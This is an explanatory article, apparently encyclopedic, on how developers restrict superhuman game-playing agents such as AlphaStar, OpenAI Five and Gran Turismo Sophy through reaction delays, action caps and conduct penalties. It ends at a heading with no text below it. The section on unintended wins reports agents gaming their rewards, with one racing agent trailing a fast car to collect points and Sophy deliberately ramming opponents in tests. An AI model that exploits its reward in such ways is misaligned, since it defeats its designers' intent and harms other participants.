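# Fairness and Sportsmanship Limits on Superhuman Game-Playing Agents

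## The games, the agents and the kinds of limit placed on them

Fairness and sportsmanship limits are restrictions that developers place on a game-playing AI system so that it competes with people on roughly human terms. Some slow the system's reactions, limit how many actions it can take, or narrow what it sees at one time. Others penalize rough play during training. The issue hardly arose in chess or Go, where players take turns and a program gains nothing from fast reactions. It became pressing when researchers turned to real-time video games, where a program can win by clicking faster and seeing more than any person, without making better decisions. Most of the work has involved three systems: AlphaStar, built by Google's DeepMind laboratory for the strategy game StarCraft II; OpenAI Five, built by OpenAI for the team game Dota 2; and Gran Turismo Sophy, built by Sony AI for a motor-racing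 simulation.

### How the agents learn

All three learned by reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which a program (the agent) adjusts itself to collect more reward from its environment. At each step *t* the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward *r*<sub>t</sub>, which may be zero. Training raises the expected value of the sum *r*<sub>t</sub> + γ*r*<sub>t+1</sub> + γ²*r*<sub>t+2</sub> + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The choice of γ matters a good deal in long games. OpenAI (2018) reported raising γ for OpenAI Five from 0.998, which halves a reward's weight every 46 seconds of play, to 0.9997, which halves it every five minutes. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, used no discount for AlphaStar's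 win-or-loss reward, so a win after twenty minutes counted as much as a win after five.

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its actions. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a function from the history of observations to a probability distribution over actions. In practice it is a neural network, with about 159 million adjustable numbers in OpenAI Five and 139 million in AlphaStar. Because the network outputs probabilities, the agent tries different actions in similar situations, and training raises the probability of those that turned out better than expected.

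An outcome-only reward is a training signal that depends on the final result and not on how the agent reached it. AlphaStar's main reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. This kind of reward matches the goal, but it arrives only once per game, after thousands of actions, and doesn't show which of them mattered. Developers therefore often add a shaped reward, which gives smaller amounts for things that usually go with winning. OpenAI Five received 5 points for a win, but also 0.006 for each unit of gold and 2.25 for each of the enemy's outermost towers, and it lost a point when its hero died. OpenAI also tried training on wins and losses alone. In a one-against-one version of the game, learning was about ten times slower and reached a lower level. In the full five-a-side game, a small-scale run still produced an agent well above a hand-written script that can beat beginners.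 Shaping therefore mainly sped up learning rather than making it possible.

In self-play the agent practises against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. OpenAI Five began with random play and did not imitate human games. It played 80 per cent of its games against its current self and the rest against older versions, because an agent that meets only its latest copy can forget how to handle other styles. AlphaStar first learned by imitating 971,000 recorded games between people. It then trained in a league of its own past copies and "exploiter" agents, some of which had only to find its weaknesses. Throughout, the training procedure penalised it for drifting from the imitated play, and this pull towards human-like behaviour is its human prior. Sophy needed opponents other than copies of itself. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) point out in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo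 drivers with deep reinforcement learning* that a person may brake for a difficult corner a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would, and an agent that has raced only itself will run into the back of them. They therefore added older agents and the game's slower built-in drivers to Sophy's opponents.

### What decides each game

Blizzard's StarCraft II is usually played one against one. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, gathers resources, builds an army and scouts the opponent. A player who loses every building loses the game. A match of about ten minutes takes thousands of actions, some on the economy and some on units that may number in the hundreds. No person can steer hundreds of units separately, so hand speed limits how well people play. Attention limits them too, because the screen shows one part of the map in detail and only an overview of the rest. An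 attack may succeed because the defender was looking elsewhere.

Players distinguish micro, the fast control of individual units in a fight, from macro, the long-range decisions on economy, army and timing. Suppose two armies of ten identical shooting units meet. Macro determined the size of the armies and when they met, and micro now determines who wins. If one player pulls each damaged unit out of range just before it dies, and sends it back once the enemy has switched targets, that army stays near full strength while the other shrinks. A person can do this for a few units at a time, but an unrestricted program can do it for all ten continuously, and so win fights against a player who planned better.

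The usual measure of hand speed is actions per minute (APM). People inflate the figure by repeating the same click, so StarCraft II also reports effective actions per minute (EPM), which leaves out redundant inputs. Neither number measures precision. Vinyals and colleagues caution that an agent's actions are hard to compare with a person's, since a computer can execute a different, exact action at every step.

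Two ratings, Elo and MMR, measure playing strength, and in both the gap between two players predicts how often one beats the other. For games among their own agents, Vinyals and colleagues used a version of Elo in which a player who is *d* points ahead wins with probability 1 / (1 + e<sup>−d/400</sup>), so a 400-point lead means winning about 73 per cent of the time. (The usual chess formula has 10 in place of e, which gives about 91 per cent for the same lead.) Blizzard uses MMR, or Match Making Rating, to pair online StarCraft II players of similar strength. Under MMR, the probability of winning is close to Φ(*d*/568), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a 400-point lead means winning about 76 per cent of the time. The zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary. Vinyals and colleagues set it at the game's strong "elite" bot in one analysis and at a bot that never acts in another,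 so Elo figures from different experiments can't be compared directly.

Valve's Dota 2 pits two teams of five against each other for around 45 minutes. Each player controls one hero with its own abilities, earns gold to strengthen it and tries to destroy a structure, the ancient, in the enemy's base. Because each player commands only one hero, the number of clicks matters less than in StarCraft. Berner and colleagues consider reaction time the key measure of dexterity, because fights depend on whether a player responds to a spell or an ambush in time. Breadth of attention also matters, since a person has to click around the map and through menus to check positions, health and items. OpenAI Five received all of this information at every step, as roughly 16,000 numbers, although its developers took care to include only information a human player could have looked up.

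Gran Turismo Sport, from Polyphony Digital, is a racing simulation for the PlayStation. Wurman and colleagues tested rates between 5 and 60 actions per second and found no substantial gain above ten. Contact between cars matters far more than rapid input. Cars run inches apart at the limit of their grip, and a small bump at the wrong moment can send a rival off the track. Human stewards therefore review incidents, assign blame and give penalties, and the game forces a penalised car to slow to 100 km/h in certain zones. Stewards tolerate a little accidental contact, and their written rules leave much to judgement, so a driver needs etiquette as well as speed.

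### New strategies and unintended wins

Training on results alone reinforces whatever behavior tended to come before a win. The agent gets the same +1 reward whether it won through a clever plan, by clicking faster than a human can, or by shoving an opponent into the barrier. The same process can therefore produce an idea that experts admire or a win by means that the game's designers never had in mind.

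Some agents trained with shaped rewards, rather than rewards for the outcome alone, still learned behaviours that no term in the reward described. OpenAI Five gave early gold and experience to its support heroes, who usually get resources last in human teams, and so reached its peak damage sooner. A related agent learned creep blocking, in which a hero slows its own side's foot soldiers by standing in their way, during a run that a team member had left going while on holiday. OpenAI had previously taught that skill with a dedicated reward, but this run had none. After driving against a recording of Sophy's laps, the champion Igor Fraga said of its cornering lines that "it was not a possibility before because we never realized it".

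The same freedom also lets agents win in unintended ways. According to Vinyals and colleagues, the most successful earlier StarCraft bots executed tens of thousands of actions per minute or viewed the entire map at once. Blizzard had designed the game around human limits, and a bot without them makes some of its opponent's strategies worthless. In racing, Wurman and colleagues found that an agent rewarded only for progress would learn to sit behind a fast car and collect points without risking a pass. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) describes a more serious problem. In tests a week before the first public event, in July 2021, the agent crashed into opponents on purpose, and Polyphony Digital's testers warned that it would face disqualification.

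Developers wanted to separate strategy from reflexes because their scientific claims depended on it. Berner and colleagues wanted to study strategic planning and high-level decisions, and an agent that wins through its reflexes is poor evidence about either. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* objected that superhuman micro undermines the idea that AlphaStar had out-thought anyone. In the same article, the AI researcher Vanessa Volz added that some of its strategies were unfamiliar to the professionals, so it may have surprised them more than it out-thought them. Limiting an agent's speed would not remove this advantage, because unfamiliar strategies catch people out the first time they face them. Sony also had a practical motive, since it wanted an opponent that could go into the game for ordinary players.

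### Three places for a limit

A developer can put a limit in the interface, in the reward or in the match conditions.

An interface limit restricts what the agent observes, or how quickly or often it can act, and is enforced separately from the reward. AlphaStar's commands, for example, pass through a monitoring layer that enforces an action cap, which limits the number of actions in each five-second window. The agent cannot exceed the cap, however much it would gain by doing so. Within the cap, it can use all its actions on one fight or play a strategy that nobody has seen before. Because its actions are limited, it has to learn which ones are worth taking. Other interface limits include a reaction delay, which postpones the agent's response to new information, and a camera interface, which gives full detail only inside a movable window. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, a technique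 known as frame skip, partly to bring its reactions closer to human scale and partly to make training faster.

A conduct penalty is a negative reward for an act that the developers count as unsporting. During training, Sophy lost reward whenever it was involved in a collision, regardless of fault. This discouraged collisions but did not make them impossible. If a collision carries a penalty of *c* and the agent can expect to gain *g* from it, training favours the collision whenever *g* is larger than *c*. The agent collects no reward on race day, so any restraint it shows then was learned in training. AlphaStar's human prior also acts as a penalty during training, but it penalises all unusual play, whether or not it is unsporting.

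A match condition is a rule that the organisers set for a particular contest, such as which characters, maps or cars players may use. OpenAI Five's matches allowed 17 of the game's 117 heroes and excluded items that let a player control several units at once. Such conditions bind both sides and don't change the agent's speed, vision or roughness. They can also help the agent. With 17 heroes there are 4,900,896 ways to fill two teams, few enough for Berner and colleagues to compute the agent's estimated chance of winning with each one in advance and choose heroes from the results. With all 117 heroes the number would exceed 10<sup>16</sup>. OpenAI admitted in 2018 that its restricted pool made the game very different from Dota at the elite level. DeepMind emphasised in *AlphaStar* (2019) that its agent played "without any game restrictions", though the agent used only four of the seven maps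 then in rotation, which is the minimum that human players must also select.

A limit in one place cannot substitute for a limit in another. An action cap would not have stopped Sophy from ramming, and a collision penalty does not affect how fast a StarCraft agent clicks. Vinyals and colleagues, who chose AlphaStar's limits in consultation with professional players and Blizzard employees, acknowledge that developers had no standard to follow. The table covers the final research version of each system.

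| System and game | Years | Developer | Reward in training | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, StarCraft II | 2018–2019 | DeepMind | Win, draw or loss, plus pseudo-rewards for following human strategies and a penalty for departing from human play | Interface: action cap, camera interface, reaction delay. Match: one against one, four maps |
| OpenAI Five, Dota 2 | 2018–2019 | OpenAI | Shaped: winning, gold, experience, kills and buildings, minus the opposing team's average | Interface: frame skip and the resulting reaction delay. Match: 17 of 117 heroes, no items for controlling several units |
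| Gran Turismo Sophy, Gran Turismo Sport | 2020–2021 | Sony AI, with Polyphony Digital and Sony Interactive Entertainment | Shaped: progress and passing, minus penalties for leaving the track, hitting walls and (on two of the three tracks) sliding tyres | Reward: conduct penalties for collisions. Interface: ten actions per second, no control of gears. Match: three combinations of car and track |

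## Reaction time: delaying the agent's response

People take about a quarter of a second to respond to something they see, even in a laboratory with nothing else to do. A program that reads the game's internal state can respond on the next frame, which comes after 33 milliseconds in Dota 2 and 17 in a game that runs at 60 frames a second. Developers have narrowed this gap with a reaction delay, measured from when new information appears to the first action that can depend on it. To create the delay, some agents look at the game less often or act on old observations, some send their actions through a queue, and AlphaStar chooses when to look next.

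### Where OpenAI Five's 217 milliseconds come from

Berner and colleagues explain the timing in an appendix. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, so a bot could in theory send a new order every 33.3 ms. OpenAI Five uses a frame skip of four, so it can observe the game and act only 7.5 times a second. If an enemy spell starts just after one observation, the agent can't detect it until the next.

The network also needs time to compute its choice, and OpenAI let the game run during the computation instead of pausing it. The engine sends the network an observation, plays four more frames, and then collects the network's action. Each action therefore responds to the state of the game one step earlier.

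If one observation covers frames 1 to 4, the network processes it during frames 5 to 8 and can respond in frame 9 at the earliest. The delay is therefore five frames for an enemy spell cast in frame 4 and eight frames for one cast in frame 1. A spell is equally likely to start on any of the four frames, so the average delay is (5 + 6 + 7 + 8) / 4 = 6.5 frames, or 217 ms, with a minimum of 167 ms and a maximum of 267 ms.

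Fairness was only one reason for this design. Berner and colleagues justify the one-step lag only by computing efficiency, because it lets the game and the network run in parallel without waiting for each other. Without the lag, the delay would be one to four frames, or about 83 ms on average. The lag therefore accounts for 133 of the 217 ms.

Frame skip can also make an agent less precise, since it can no longer choose the exact frame on which to act. OpenAI tried to avoid this by having the agent also choose which of the four frames each action should land on. The agent never learned to use this option, and Berner and colleagues found that acting at the start of each group worked better.

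The paper compares the agent's 217 ms with 250 ms, the typical human visual reaction time in controlled experiments. Berner and colleagues found little reliable data on professional Dota players, and think 250 ms probably understates how long people take during a real game. The averages also don't show that a person's delay depends on attention, while OpenAI Five's is the same whatever is happening in the game. A player waiting for one particular spell may respond about as fast as the agent, but a player checking an item shop when the spell lands will be far slower. The agent avoids this problem because it receives the whole visible game state at every step.

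### The change from 80 to 200 milliseconds

The agent had previously reacted faster. In June 2018 OpenAI gave its average reaction time as 80 ms and acknowledged that this was faster than a human's. In The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018), Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, explained that on average the agent saw an event 1.5 frames after it happened and could respond on the next frame, for a total of 2.5 frames of 33 ms, or 82.5 ms. He likened it to playing with your eyes closed and opening them every four frames.

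OpenAI's earlier bot, which played Dota one against one in 2017, had a reaction time of 67 ms, or two frames. OpenAI thought that speed mattered most in that format, where a single duel decides the game. It still called the contest "relatively equitable" because people had learned from the bot and adapted to it, and dozens of professionals had used it for practice. But players can adapt to a faster opponent by avoiding exchanges that depend on speed, so their success would not show that the speed gave no advantage.

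OpenAI increased the agent's reaction time to 200 ms in July 2018, when it announced an exhibition match for 5 August against some of the best players in the world. It described the new reaction time as "much closer to human level" and said it had seen no evidence of changes in gameplay, since the agent's strength came "more from teamwork and coordination than reflexes". OpenAI gave no reason for the increase beyond closeness to human level. A later article in The Register (2018) said OpenAI wanted to give human players a chance, but this was the newspaper's own wording.

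OpenAI did not say how it added the extra time, but it seems to have come from the one-step lag, which adds four frames, exactly the difference between Brockman's 2.5 frames and the final 6.5. If so, the same change made the agent both fairer and more efficient to run.

The statement that play did not change deserves some caution, because other changes were announced at the same time. The agent's hero pool grew from five to 18, and it began playing with two central parts of the game, wards (which reveal areas of the map) and Roshan (a powerful neutral monster). A small loss from slower reactions would have been hard to spot among these changes. Berner and colleagues later published experiments that varied the batch size, the age of the training data and the planning horizon, but none compared the same agent at 80 and 200 ms.

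The August match gives some indirect evidence. According to OpenAI (2018), the agent won the first two games in under 25 minutes each. It lost the third after the audience deliberately chose a bad set of heroes for it, which left it with an estimated 2.9 per cent chance of winning before play began. The change of heroes therefore affected its chances far more than the delay had, as far as OpenAI had noticed. Blitz, one of the human players, said afterwards that the only mechanical difference he noticed was the speed of one disabling spell, and that it had little effect on the game.

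Even with its reactions slowed to a human level, OpenAI Five kept another advantage because it made decisions much faster than a human team. In PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, a player described how human teams approach a fight and stop to consider whether they are the stronger side, while the agent "would just instantly start attacking". A delay of 200 ms does not remove this advantage. The laboratory figure of 250 ms measures how quickly someone responds to a simple signal. People take longer to judge whether five heroes can beat another five, and longer still to agree on it with four teammates. OpenAI Five makes that judgement in the same 217 ms it takes to react to a simple signal.

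### Results with the longer delay

OpenAI had already raised OpenAI Five's reaction time when the agent lost both of its games at The International, the annual world championship, in August 2018. It lost to the professional team paiN Gaming in 52 minutes and to a team of Chinese players in 46. Between October and February it won all ten of its private games against three professional teams. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0, in games of 38 and 21 minutes.

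OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement to eight times more training computation. The version that beat OG won 99.9 per cent of its games against the version that had lost in August, but this overstates the improvement because they played on a game update that the older version had never trained on. Still, the agent lost to professionals one year and beat the champions the next with a delay of roughly 200 ms both times, so the delay alone did not decide the results.

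Spectators found the play more believable. Irpan (2019), blogging about the OG match, thought the agent looked like a player with very good mechanics, not superhuman ones, and that its best moves looked very difficult but possible for a person. He didn't know whether OpenAI had added a delay, but guessed there was a fixed lag between choosing an action and carrying it out, which is close to how the system worked. But if he was comparing the match with those of August 2018, the delay cannot explain the improvement, because OpenAI had announced the delay before then.

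A few days later OpenAI opened the agent to the public in an event called the Arena. From 18 to 21 April, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against OpenAI Five, which won 99.4 per cent of them. Berner and colleagues counted games that the human side abandoned as wins for the agent, and these made up 3,140 of its 7,215 wins. It won 4,075 of the 4,117 games that people played to the end, or 99.0 per cent. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once.

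The Arena was meant to test whether creative players could exploit the agent, and its results are weak evidence about whether the delay made the contest fair. Irpan reports that OG's captain, N0tail, saw flaws in how the agent handled vision (what each side can see of the map) rather than in its speed, and expected OG to win "very very reliably" if it could play fifty games.

### AlphaStar's choice of when to look

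AlphaStar's delay has two parts, and only one of them works like OpenAI Five's. One part is the roughly 110 ms that Vinyals and colleagues measured between the agent observing a frame and the game executing its response. It comes from network latency and the time needed to process the observation and compute an action. This delay existed only in live matches, so the agent played people with a handicap it had not trained with.

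The agent chooses the other part of the delay. Each action specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before looking at the game again. The agent cannot respond to anything until that wait ends. The waits averaged 370 ms and could last several seconds.

A little mathematics shows how this affects its response to surprises. Call the length of a wait *w*, and suppose that an enemy attack begins at a random moment. If every wait lasted exactly 370 ms, the attack would on average begin halfway through one and go unseen for another 185 ms. When waits vary, a random moment is more likely to fall inside a long one, and the average time until the next look becomes

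E[*w*²] / (2E[*w*]),

where E stands for the average. This is never less than 185 ms when the mean wait is 370 ms, and it can be much more. Suppose nine waits in ten last 200 ms and the tenth lasts 1,900 ms. The mean is still 370 ms, but a surprise now goes unseen for about 536 ms on average. Adding the 110 ms of processing puts the average response at no less than 295 ms in the even case and about 646 ms in the uneven one. Vinyals and colleagues don't publish this calculation, but a diagram in their paper marks the requested wait at about 200 ms, which would fit a pattern of many short waits and a few long ones.

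The calculation assumes that attacks come at random, but in practice the agent can partly predict them, so the wait is a planning decision as well as a handicap. An agent that expects a fight can ask for short waits and follow it closely. An agent that has just sent its workers to gather minerals, with no enemy nearby, can wait two seconds without any disadvantage. Waiting in quiet moments also helps the agent stay within its action cap, because it uses fewer actions. The wait hurts the agent only when its prediction is wrong, and a person who turns to the economy at the wrong moment is hurt in much the same way.

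AlphaStar learned this timing from human games first and then through reinforcement learning. Vinyals and colleagues tested the network's components on agents that had only imitated people, and found that adding action delays to a basic design raised the win rate against the game's elite bot from zero to 7 per cent. Later additions brought much larger gains, taking the rate to 87 per cent, though the order in which they added the components may have affected the gain from delays. The result suggests that choosing when to act is a skill as well as a restriction.

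The flexibility makes fairness harder to judge. OpenAI Five's delay has a fixed range that an outsider can check from the design. AlphaStar's delay is at least about 110 ms, and how much longer it is at any moment depends on what the agent has decided.

### Why delay makes learning harder

The papers on AlphaStar and OpenAI Five contain no test of one agent at several reaction delays, but research on Super Smash Bros. Melee does. Melee is a Nintendo fighting game from 2001 with a long-running tournament scene. Players try to knock each other off a platform, and many exchanges last a fraction of a second.

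Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee*, trained an agent with no added delay. It read positions, speeds and current moves from the game's memory on every other frame, so it could respond in about 33 ms. Its reward was +1 or −1 for each knock-out, with a small amount for damage. After two weeks of self-play, the researchers took it to two major tournaments. They list results against ten players ranked 16th to 70th. The agent scored more knock-outs than it conceded against each of them, 65 to 36 in total. It could play only one character on one stage.

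The researchers wanted to slow the agent down by skipping more frames, but they couldn't. Some characters can make a short jump only if the player releases the button within two frames of pressing it, which experienced people do routinely. Frame skip is an imperfect model of human limits because people react slowly to surprises but can time a planned movement to within a few hundredths of a second. Skipping frames takes away the agent's superhuman reactions, but it also takes away precise timing that humans have.

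Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018), in *At Human Speed*, used a queue of length *d* instead. The agent puts each new action at the back, and the game executes the one at the front, so every action takes effect *d* steps after the agent chose it. The agent can still act often and time its inputs precisely, but it cannot respond quickly to anything new. They took 15 frames (250 ms) as the average human reaction time in this game and 12 frames (200 ms) as the fastest plausible one.

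They first tested the queue on six older Atari games, with delays from zero to 333 ms. Scores fell as the delay grew in five of the games, and results were mixed in the sixth, Ms. Pacman. In Smash Bros., they trained agents for a day against the game's strongest built-in computer player, with delays from zero to 250 ms. Longer delays slowed learning and substantially lowered the final reward.

A delayed agent has to choose an action without knowing what situation it will take effect in. After 200 milliseconds, its character may be jumping, lying on the ground or stunned by a hit, and the right move is different in each case. A character in Smash Bros. has more than three hundred such states. The agent can in principle work out which state it will be in from the actions already in its queue, but with *A* available actions and a delay of *d* steps, there are *A*<sup>*d*</sup> possible queues.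 The 2017 Smash Bros. agent had 54 actions, so a delay of six steps gives about 25 billion.

Firoiu and colleagues' solution was to have the agent predict the present. They trained a second network to estimate the next state of the game from the current state and an action. If *s*<sub>t</sub> is the latest state the agent has seen and *a*<sub>t−d</sub>, …, *a*<sub>t−1</sub> are the actions in the queue, the agent starts from *s*<sub>t</sub> and applies the network *d* times, once for each waiting action:

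ŝ<sub>0</sub> = *s*<sub>t</sub>, ŝ<sub>i+1</sub> = *P*(ŝ<sub>i</sub>, *a*<sub>t−d+i</sub>).

The last estimate, ŝ<sub>d</sub>, is a forecast of the game when the new action will take effect, and the agent uses this forecast to choose the action. The researchers compare this to human vision, in which the brain places a moving object where it should be by now rather than where the eye last recorded it. During training, they also stopped crediting an action with any reward that arrived before the game had executed that action.

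When agents with a 200 ms delay played each other, the one that predicted all four steps beat the ones that predicted two or none by a wide margin. Against the game's own computer player, the predictive agents did slightly worse. That opponent is easy to exploit, and the extra network made training slower.

The researchers then invited Professor Pro, the top player in the United Kingdom and 41st in the world, to play tournament-format games.

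| Agent's delay | Prediction | Training | Games won and lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps (about 208 ms) | None | 7 days | 0–6 |
| 6 steps (about 208 ms) | 6 steps | 3 days | 3–5 |
| 7 steps (about 242 ms) | 7 steps | 10 days | 2–5 |

The millisecond figures include the average half-frame that frame skip adds. The numbers are small and come from one opponent, but the predictive agent did better than the non-predictive one with less than half the training. None of the three agents beat him, whereas the 2017 agent had come out ahead of players with a similar ranking. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different training methods and counted results differently, but it is still a reason to think that a good part of the earlier agent's margin came from its reaction speed.

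Prediction doesn't fully remove the handicap, because the network treats the opponent as part of the environment and so cannot foresee a deliberate change of plan. Prediction also takes computing time, and at a delay of nine steps, or about 300 ms, the agent ran too slowly to play a person live. Firoiu and colleagues point out that Smash Bros. is faster than Dota 2 or StarCraft II, so the same delay hurts an agent more there. This may be why OpenAI saw no change in play after adding more than 100 ms of delay.

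### How a delay can preserve a game's strategy

*FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) gives evidence that a delay can determine whether an agent learns the game at all, in addition to being a handicap the agent has to overcome. One researcher from Como Research and two from the games company Riot Games built FootsiesGym, a free research environment, around *Footsies*, a small open-source fighting game. Two characters face each other on a flat stage. They can walk, dash, block and attack, and whoever lands a special attack wins the round. A player can block three times, and the next attack breaks through and leaves the player open.

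Larger fighting games also have combos, long memorised sequences that follow a successful hit and reward precise execution. *Footsies* leaves them out and keeps the part where both players move back and forth looking for an opening. As in rock-paper-scissors, each option beats some and loses to others, so a good player has to mix options and guess what the opponent will do.

FootsiesGym executes each action a configurable number of frames after the agent selects it. The game runs at 60 frames a second, the agent acts on every fourth frame, and the default delay is eight frames, or 133 ms. McDonald and colleagues report that with no delay, play collapses into "degenerate, purely reactive strategies". As the delay grows, agents can respond to fewer attacks on sight and have to predict the rest. At very long delays, play becomes close to random.

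An appendix explains the mechanism using the game's frame data. Every attack has a startup, the frames before it can hit, and a recovery, the frames afterwards in which the attacker can't act. A defender can block by responding within the startup, or punish a missed attack by responding within its recovery. An attack can begin at any point between two of the agent's looks, so an agent with a delay of *D* frames responds between *D* and *D* + 4 frames after the attack begins. The agent can always block on reaction if *D* + 4 is no longer than the startup, sometimes if only *D* is, and never if *D* is longer than the startup. This rule gives the following results for the four attacks.

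| Attack | Startup (frames) | Recovery (frames) | Block on reaction, no delay | Block, 8-frame delay | Block, 12-frame delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral attack | 4 | 16 | Always | Never | Never |
| Directional attack | 3 | 15 | Sometimes | Never | Never |
| Neutral special | 11 | 29 | Always | Sometimes | Never |
| Directional special | 2 | 47 | Sometimes | Never | Never |

With no delay, a defender has at least a chance of blocking everything on sight, so waiting is better than attacking first. At 12 frames, or 200 ms, the defender can't block any attack on sight and has to guess. By the same rule, the agent can still punish most missed attacks at that delay, because the recovery periods are longer. Attacking and defending are then both risky, and this balance makes the game strategic for people. Firoiu and colleagues also took 12 frames as the fastest plausible delay for a human.

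McDonald and colleagues tested the effect by training agents through self-play with delays of zero and 12 frames, keeping everything else the same. They ran each version five times and measured it against one opponent that pressed buttons at random and another that did nothing. The agent with no delay won more often than the 12-frame agent against the random opponent, which kept giving it something to respond to. But it failed completely against the motionless opponent because it waited until time ran out for an attack that never came. The 12-frame agent beat the motionless opponent nearly every time.

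The 2017 Smash Bros. agent had a similar flaw. One player found that if he crouched at the edge of the stage, the agent would not attack and eventually fell off the other side. Firoiu and colleagues suspected that the agent had never encountered such an odd strategy in self-play. The *Footsies* result suggests that the agent's instant reactions may have contributed, since an agent that can answer any attack gains little by learning to start one.

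This is the most direct evidence that a reaction delay can protect a game's strategy as well as even out a contest, but it is rather thin. The experiment compared only two delays, so it cannot show at what delay strategic play appears or disappears. McDonald and colleagues state that long delays lead to near-random play but publish no measurements of it. Beating an opponent who never moves shows that an agent is willing to attack, but not that it mixes its options well. The experiment had no human players, so it doesn't show whether people would find the delayed agent a better opponent.

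Agents were still passive at the default delay of eight frames. McDonald and colleagues trained agents with four learning methods at this delay, and as the agents improved, they all became more reactive and less inclined to approach an opponent who stood still. When new agents were trained specifically to beat each finished one, the finished agents rarely won. At eight frames an agent can still sometimes block the neutral special on sight, so some of the incentive to wait remains. McDonald and colleagues advise choosing the delay from the game's frame data, so a figure such as 200 ms cannot simply be carried over from one game to another.

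## Action-rate caps: how often the agent may act

A reaction delay limits how soon an agent responds, but not how much it does afterward. An agent that waits 300 milliseconds and then gives twenty exact orders in the next second can still win fights that no person could win. DeepMind therefore gave AlphaStar an action cap. The 2018 version was so loose that it started a long argument about whether the agent had won through strategy or fast clicking, and DeepMind tightened it in 2019.

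### The matches of December 2018

In December 2018, a preliminary version of AlphaStar beat two StarCraft professionals from Team Liquid, winning 5–0 against Dario "TLO" Wünsch and, after another week of training, 5–0 against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. Every game was on the same map, and both sides always played Protoss, one of StarCraft's three races. Protoss was MaNa's usual race, but TLO normally plays Zerg. DeepMind announced the results on 24 January 2019, the same day that MaNa won a live game against a prototype with a restricted camera.

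DeepMind set simultaneous caps on the agent of 600 actions per minute (APM) over any 5 seconds, 400 over 15 seconds, 320 over 30 seconds and 300 over a full minute, and discarded any actions above them. It took these figures from statistics on human players. The 5-second cap allowed 50 actions, and the agent could use all of them in one fight.

The announcement gave AlphaStar's mean speed as 277 APM, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, so the agent appeared slower than both. DeepMind concluded that it had won through better decisions "rather than superior click-rate, faster reaction times, or the raw interface". But the experiment behind this conclusion compared an agent that could see the whole map with one that had to move a camera. The two reached almost the same strength, which is evidence about the value of seeing more of the map but doesn't show how much clicking faster helps.

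Averages also hide bursts. A player who plays at 120 APM for nine minutes and at 600 for one minute averages 168, although that one minute may decide the game. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure was high because he used rapid-fire hot-keys, which repeat a command while he holds the key down, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of either player.

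Many viewers had already noticed the bursts. In the fourth game against MaNa, AlphaStar controlled groups of Stalkers, a basic Protoss unit, on three fronts at once, and the game's counter passed 1,500 APM. One player wrote in *StarCraft II DeepMind demonstration Jan 24*, a thread on Team Liquid's forum, that no human can reach such a speed and that DeepMind should have set a proper limit on peak APM. The poster also argued that the bursts affected strategy, since a unit's value depends on what a player can do with it. Stalkers normally lose to Immortals, a heavier unit. An agent that can pull back each damaged Stalker in time can reasonably build almost nothing else, which would be a mistake for a person. MaNa thought that the agent won because of its mechanics, and that it had come out ahead whenever the two armies were about equal in size.

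### Why APM alone can't settle the comparison

In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019), Rick Korzekwa, a researcher at AI Impacts, used replay files, which record every command each player gave, to try to measure AlphaStar's advantage. Korzekwa began with the second game against MaNa, which looked fair on the usual measures. AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute (APM) to MaNa's 270, and its fastest five seconds reached 495 APM to MaNa's 615.

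The two players used those fast periods differently. MaNa reached his peak early in the game, when little was happening, by switching rapidly between his workers and the building that produces them without giving either a new order. Players do this to warm up their fingers, among other reasons. AlphaStar reached its peak during the battle that probably won it the game. It moved its units around dangerous spots, concentrated fire on the weakest enemies, lifted other enemies off the ground with a special ability, and kept production going at its base.

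Korzekwa then measured how fast professionals act in combat. He collected 51 replays of players known for speed and analyzed 15 of them. For each player, he took the three fastest five-second periods of the game and added two to four periods from battles. Outside combat, professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM. In combat, their peaks were mostly between 200 and 350, and he found no player who clearly exceeded 400 to 450 without spam or unrelated economy commands. One player won a professional game with a combat peak of 215.

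AlphaStar's combat peaks were much higher, reaching about 500 APM or more in each of its five wins over MaNa. Korzekwa counted 14 times when it averaged over 400 APM for five seconds in combat, and six when it stayed above 500 for more than five seconds. It did so without spam or misplaced clicks. From this he concluded that the agent outpaced MaNa by enough to affect the results considerably.

Raw APM misleads in large part because it ignores accuracy and the type of action. Korzekwa describes a ten-second burst at 600 APM by Serral, a Zerg player who was then the best in the world. About a third of the commands came from holding down a single key to turn larvae into soldiers. A player can issue sixty such commands with one finger, but sending sixty units to different places takes sixty exact mouse movements. When Korzekwa added useless clicks to his own play, he averaged 130 APM instead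 of his usual 50, and the game went about as well as before.

Korzekwa's measurements have weaknesses, most of which he lists himself. He isn't an expert player, and he judged by eye whether a period counted as combat. His software sometimes misplaced events by a few seconds, which matters when the periods last only five seconds. The sample of human games is small. AlphaStar used about 500 APM in every win, but that doesn't prove it needed 500, since an agent with a lower cap might have won some of those games through its economy or timing. Korzekwa thinks the agent probably won through speed, but that this is harder to prove than many of DeepMind's critics supposed.

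### Did copied spam clicks lead to the loose cap?

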